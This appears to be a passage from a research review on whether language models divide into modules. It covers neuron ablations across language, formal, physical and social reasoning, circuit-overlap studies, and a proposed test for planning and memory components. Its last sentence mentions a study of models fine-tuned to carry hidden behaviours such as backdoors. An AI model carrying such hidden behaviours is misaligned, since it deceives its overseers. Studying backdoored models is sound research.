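Attribution patching scores are only estimates because they rely on a linear approximation of each activation's effect. Han and colleagues checked them by ablation. They took the neurons found for one task and, while the model worked on another, gave each neuron the activation it would have had on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

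The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points, by domain. It also shows the results for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, when the researchers instead set the neurons to their average activations.

| Neurons changed | Same domain, swapped activations | Other domains, swapped activations | Same domain, average activations (Qwen only) | Other domains, average activations (Qwen only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
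| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Formal | 32.0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 0.6 |
| Physical | 16.0 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Social | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

The overall figure of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, which supplies about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs. Giving the four domains equal weight would lower it to about 19 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the same domain and other domains was not statistically significant across the six models.

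Swapping activations removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Using average activations instead is closer to removing the neurons, and it lowered Qwen's score by at most 8 points. The model evidently keeps most of its performance without these neurons, perhaps because others take over. The damage was still selective in every domain. The results for language and reasoning form a double dissociation, which the experiments on the tool-call vector did not try to show.

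The domains look less separate when more neurons are counted. When Han and colleagues lengthened the lists from 0.1% to 5% of neurons, the overlap within domains fell from 4.3 to 1.4 times the overlap across domains. Some of this drop occurs because longer lists overlap more by chance. But changing 5% of the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B also lowered scores in the other domains by 17 points, compared with 43 in the same domain. Each domain seems to have a core of specialised neurons and to share others with the rest, much like Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

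### Could the prompts explain the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain resemble each other on the surface. Physical problems mention materials, and social ones mention people and feelings, so the neurons might respond to vocabulary rather than reasoning. Han and colleagues addressed this in two ways.

They first repeated the analysis on GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. Its neurons for language were separate from those for reasoning, but the three kinds of reasoning did not have separate neurons. If the prompts alone produced the pattern, it should have appeared in GPT-2 too. But this is limited evidence, because attribution patching looks for neurons that make the answer change, and GPT-2 usually favoured the same answer for both versions of a reasoning problem.

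The researchers also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts and measured how well these groups and the neuron-based groups matched the four domains. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, groups based on neurons scored 0.78, those based on word counts scored 0.12, and those based on a model's comparison of sentence meanings scored 0.39. Belonging to the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for each measure of similarity, although the effect was smallest when they controlled for sentence meaning.

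These controls make it unlikely that shared vocabulary explains the whole pattern. However, they cover only the prompts, not the answers, and the researchers scored neurons at the last token before the answer. Many of the formal tasks have numerical answers, so neurons that make numbers more likely as the next token could account for some of the overlap in that domain.

### Grammar tasks with little in common

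Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, had reached a more mixed conclusion with five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared two sets of five tasks. The first set tested the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and the second needed reasoning or knowledge, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they looked for a circuit, here a small set of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks. The circuit had to retain at least 85% of the model's performance when the rest of the network received activations from an altered prompt.

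The circuits for different language tasks had a median overlap of only 15%, compared with 11% between language tasks and the others. By this measure, the models had no common language module. Hanna and colleagues then ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one language task typically recovered 11% of the model's performance on another language task, but only 1% to 5% when the circuit and the task came from different groups. Although these percentages are small, a clustering algorithm applied to them put all five language tasks in a group of their own.

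The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally. Two circuits might share only a few connections, but if those are the important ones, each circuit can do part of the other's task. Han and colleagues' short lists similarly favour the most important parts, whereas a circuit that has to preserve most of the performance also includes many supporting parts, which may be less specialised. The models in the earlier study were also much smaller, so scale might explain part of the difference.

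### Modules that no single neuron belongs to

A network can also have separate modules even if every neuron takes part in several of them. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for modules of this kind by changing the coordinates they used to describe a layer's activations. If h is the list of activations, they learned a matrix Q that turns it into three blocks:

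Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

Block z_A should carry what task A needs, z_B what task B needs, and z_rest everything else. In the strictest version, Q can only reorder the neurons, so each neuron belongs to one block. A looser version lets Q rotate the coordinates, and the loosest also lets it stretch and skew them within limits.

The researchers tested the blocks by ablation in small recurrent networks with 256 units, each trained on 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report the stronger of two stimuli. They scored each pair of blocks by subtracting the larger of the two unintended drops in accuracy from the smaller of the two intended ones, counting negative results as zero. For example, if removing block A lowers accuracy by 40 points on task A and 5 on task B, while removing block B lowers it by 50 points on task B and 8 on task A,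 the score is 0.40 − 0.08 = 0.32.

How modular the network was depended on the function each unit applied to its input. With softplus, which has no upper limit, the network was modular even at the level of single units, with a score of 0.59. With tanh, which levels off at both ends, the score was zero for single units, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 with the loosest maps. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues had reported in 2019 that tanh networks lacked the clusters of specialised units found in softplus networks. Saha and colleagues show that a tanh network can still have separately removable parts.

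Searching with flexible maps might create the structure it finds, a concern that Sutter and colleagues' proof makes more serious. To check, Saha and colleagues ran controls on ten networks that had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus. The learned maps scored 0.26 on average, while random maps with the same amount of stretching scored less than 0.001 and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. The learned maps also failed to separate some pairs of tasks, as expected if they can't separate just any pair.

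The evidence from language models is weaker. One study separated grammar and meaning into two blocks in Pythia models and GPT-2 XL, then used each block to find sentences with the same structure or the same meaning. The blocks were much more selective after a rotation or a looser map than after only a reordering of neurons. The study did not remove either block to see what the model could no longer do.

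### Neurons with one main job

Several groups argued in 2026 that single neurons are easier to understand than most researchers had assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers had adopted sparse autoencoders because neurons seemed too hard to interpret.

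In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Some neurons that seem to mix unrelated topics started with one topic and spread to related ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits and depends on what counts as a single job.

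*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion paper by Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire, provides firmer measurements. The researchers wrote short descriptions of neurons in a larger Qwen model. Given only a description, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would respond to a passage, although the comparison was with random text. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

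*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes work at Anthropic that looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and adds "John" in both cases. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

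These findings make Han and colleagues' decision to count neurons look more reasonable, but a readable neuron is not a module. A neuron that adds "John" could help with a question about religion, a security report or a story about a man called John. Each prediction also depends on many neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model needs for each token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose about twentyfold. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, researchers still have to find out which ones work together.

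### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Much of the disagreement about modules comes from what each study counted. Even the word "neuron" has more than one meaning in this research.

| Study | Units | Did the functions separate? |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Single units inside MLP blocks | Yes, most clearly among the highest-scoring units |
| Hanna and colleagues | Connections, whole heads and MLP blocks, or single coordinates of their outputs | Hardly by overlap, but partly when one circuit does another's task |
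| Saha and colleagues | Combinations of units or coordinates in a layer | Often, even where single units did not separate |

A toy example shows how different units can give different answers about the same network. Suppose an MLP block has one unit for grammar, with activation g, and one for arithmetic, with activation a. The grammar unit adds g to both coordinates of the block's output. The arithmetic unit adds a to the first coordinate and subtracts it from the second. The output is then

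(g + a, g − a)

Looking inside the block reveals two specialised units. At the output, each coordinate mixes grammar with arithmetic, and removing either coordinate damages both abilities. Rotating the coordinates separates the abilities again, because the sum of the two coordinates depends only on g and their difference only on a. Someone who treats the whole block as one unit will conclude that grammar and arithmetic share a component. This last case occurs in real models, as Hanna and colleagues found that every circuit included all of the MLP blocks.

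Finding that two functions share components is therefore weak evidence against modules unless the researcher has also tried smaller units and other coordinates. Finding a separation is more informative, if random maps or shuffled labels don't produce it too. Researchers also differ in the level of description they use. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from breaking models down completely into components, partly to study their cognition at other levels of abstraction.

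### Subjects instead of jobs

An agent that books a trip might use its language neurons to read the request, its formal neurons to add up the prices and its social neurons to judge whether the customer is annoyed. Planning the trip could involve all three. Han and colleagues' modules are divided by kind of reasoning, so they don't match CoALA's components, such as planning and memory, which are the same whatever the agent is working on.

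The models' formal neurons look more like specialists in maths, logic and code than like a central executive. In people, formal reasoning depends on the multiple-demand network, which also supports executive control in many other difficult tasks. If the formal neurons did the same job, damaging them should also impair physical and social reasoning, but it lowered accuracy in other domains by only 3 points on average.

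The models could still have a planner or a memory. The clustering algorithm could only find divisions along which the tasks differed, and Han and colleagues had chosen the tasks by subject. Each task also required only a short answer to a short prompt, so the models had no sequence of actions to plan and little to keep track of.

The other two studies contain hints about memory. Three of Hanna and colleagues' tasks require the model to find out from earlier text which object is in a box, what colour an item is, or who received a bottle of water. The circuits for these three tasks overlapped by an average of 27%, well above the median of 11% for all tasks. The model might use a shared mechanism to retrieve information from the context, although the three tasks grouped together less clearly when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks.

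Saha and colleagues compared two tasks that differ in whether they require working memory. The network had to report the stronger of two stimuli, either when they appeared together or when a delay separated them. No map produced a double dissociation. But the delayed task includes everything the immediate one requires, so damage to the shared comparison should always impair both. Damage to a memory component would impair only the delayed task, and the researchers' score does not count that result.

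Han and colleagues suggest that modules develop because computations that happen at the same time would otherwise interfere with one another. A reader of a detective story, for example, has to follow the grammar, the suspects' motives and the path of a bullet all at once. An agent has to follow its plan while it keeps track of what it has found, so it might develop separate modules for planning and memory for the same reason.

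### A test for planning, memory and control

Han and colleagues did not run their test on these functions, but their method could be adapted with a new set of tasks. The tasks would need to combine each job with several subjects, so that a researcher could tell the effects of the two apart. For example:

| Job | Travel | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Planning: what to do first | The hotel depends on the flight, or the flight on the hotel | File A depends on file B, or B on A |
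| Memory: what an earlier message said | The traveller prefers an aisle or a window seat | The tests are in one folder or another |
| Control: continue or try again | The booking succeeded or failed | The command succeeded or failed |

Each cell describes a pair of prompts that differ in one detail and require different next steps. The model would choose between options labelled A and B, in random order, so that the overlap couldn't come from neurons for particular words or tools.

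If "planner" names a real part of the model, planning a trip should share more neurons with planning a repair than with remembering the traveller's seat. If the model divides its work only by subject, planning the trip should share more neurons with remembering the seat. The researcher would then disable the neurons found for planning trips. If the model has a planner, this should also disrupt the order of steps in programming, but leave memory, grammar and the format of tool calls intact. That result would pass both the selective removal test and the reuse test.

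The method would need some changes. Han and colleagues scored only MLP neurons, but the experiments with rhymes and N-back showed that attention heads do much of the retrieval of earlier text, so the researcher would have to score the heads as well. It would also make sense to score positions before the last token, because an agent may settle on a plan well before it acts. If no single units separated the jobs, Saha and colleagues' maps might still separate them, with shuffled labels as a control.

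Running the test on the same model before and after end-to-end reinforcement learning would show whether training creates the division. If planning neurons were already separate in the base model, reinforcement learning probably adapted an existing part, whereas separation only after training would suggest that learning to act over many steps produced the division. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that fine-tuned models reuse neuron functions from pretraining, but it studied models trained to have hidden behaviours such as backdoors, not agents.
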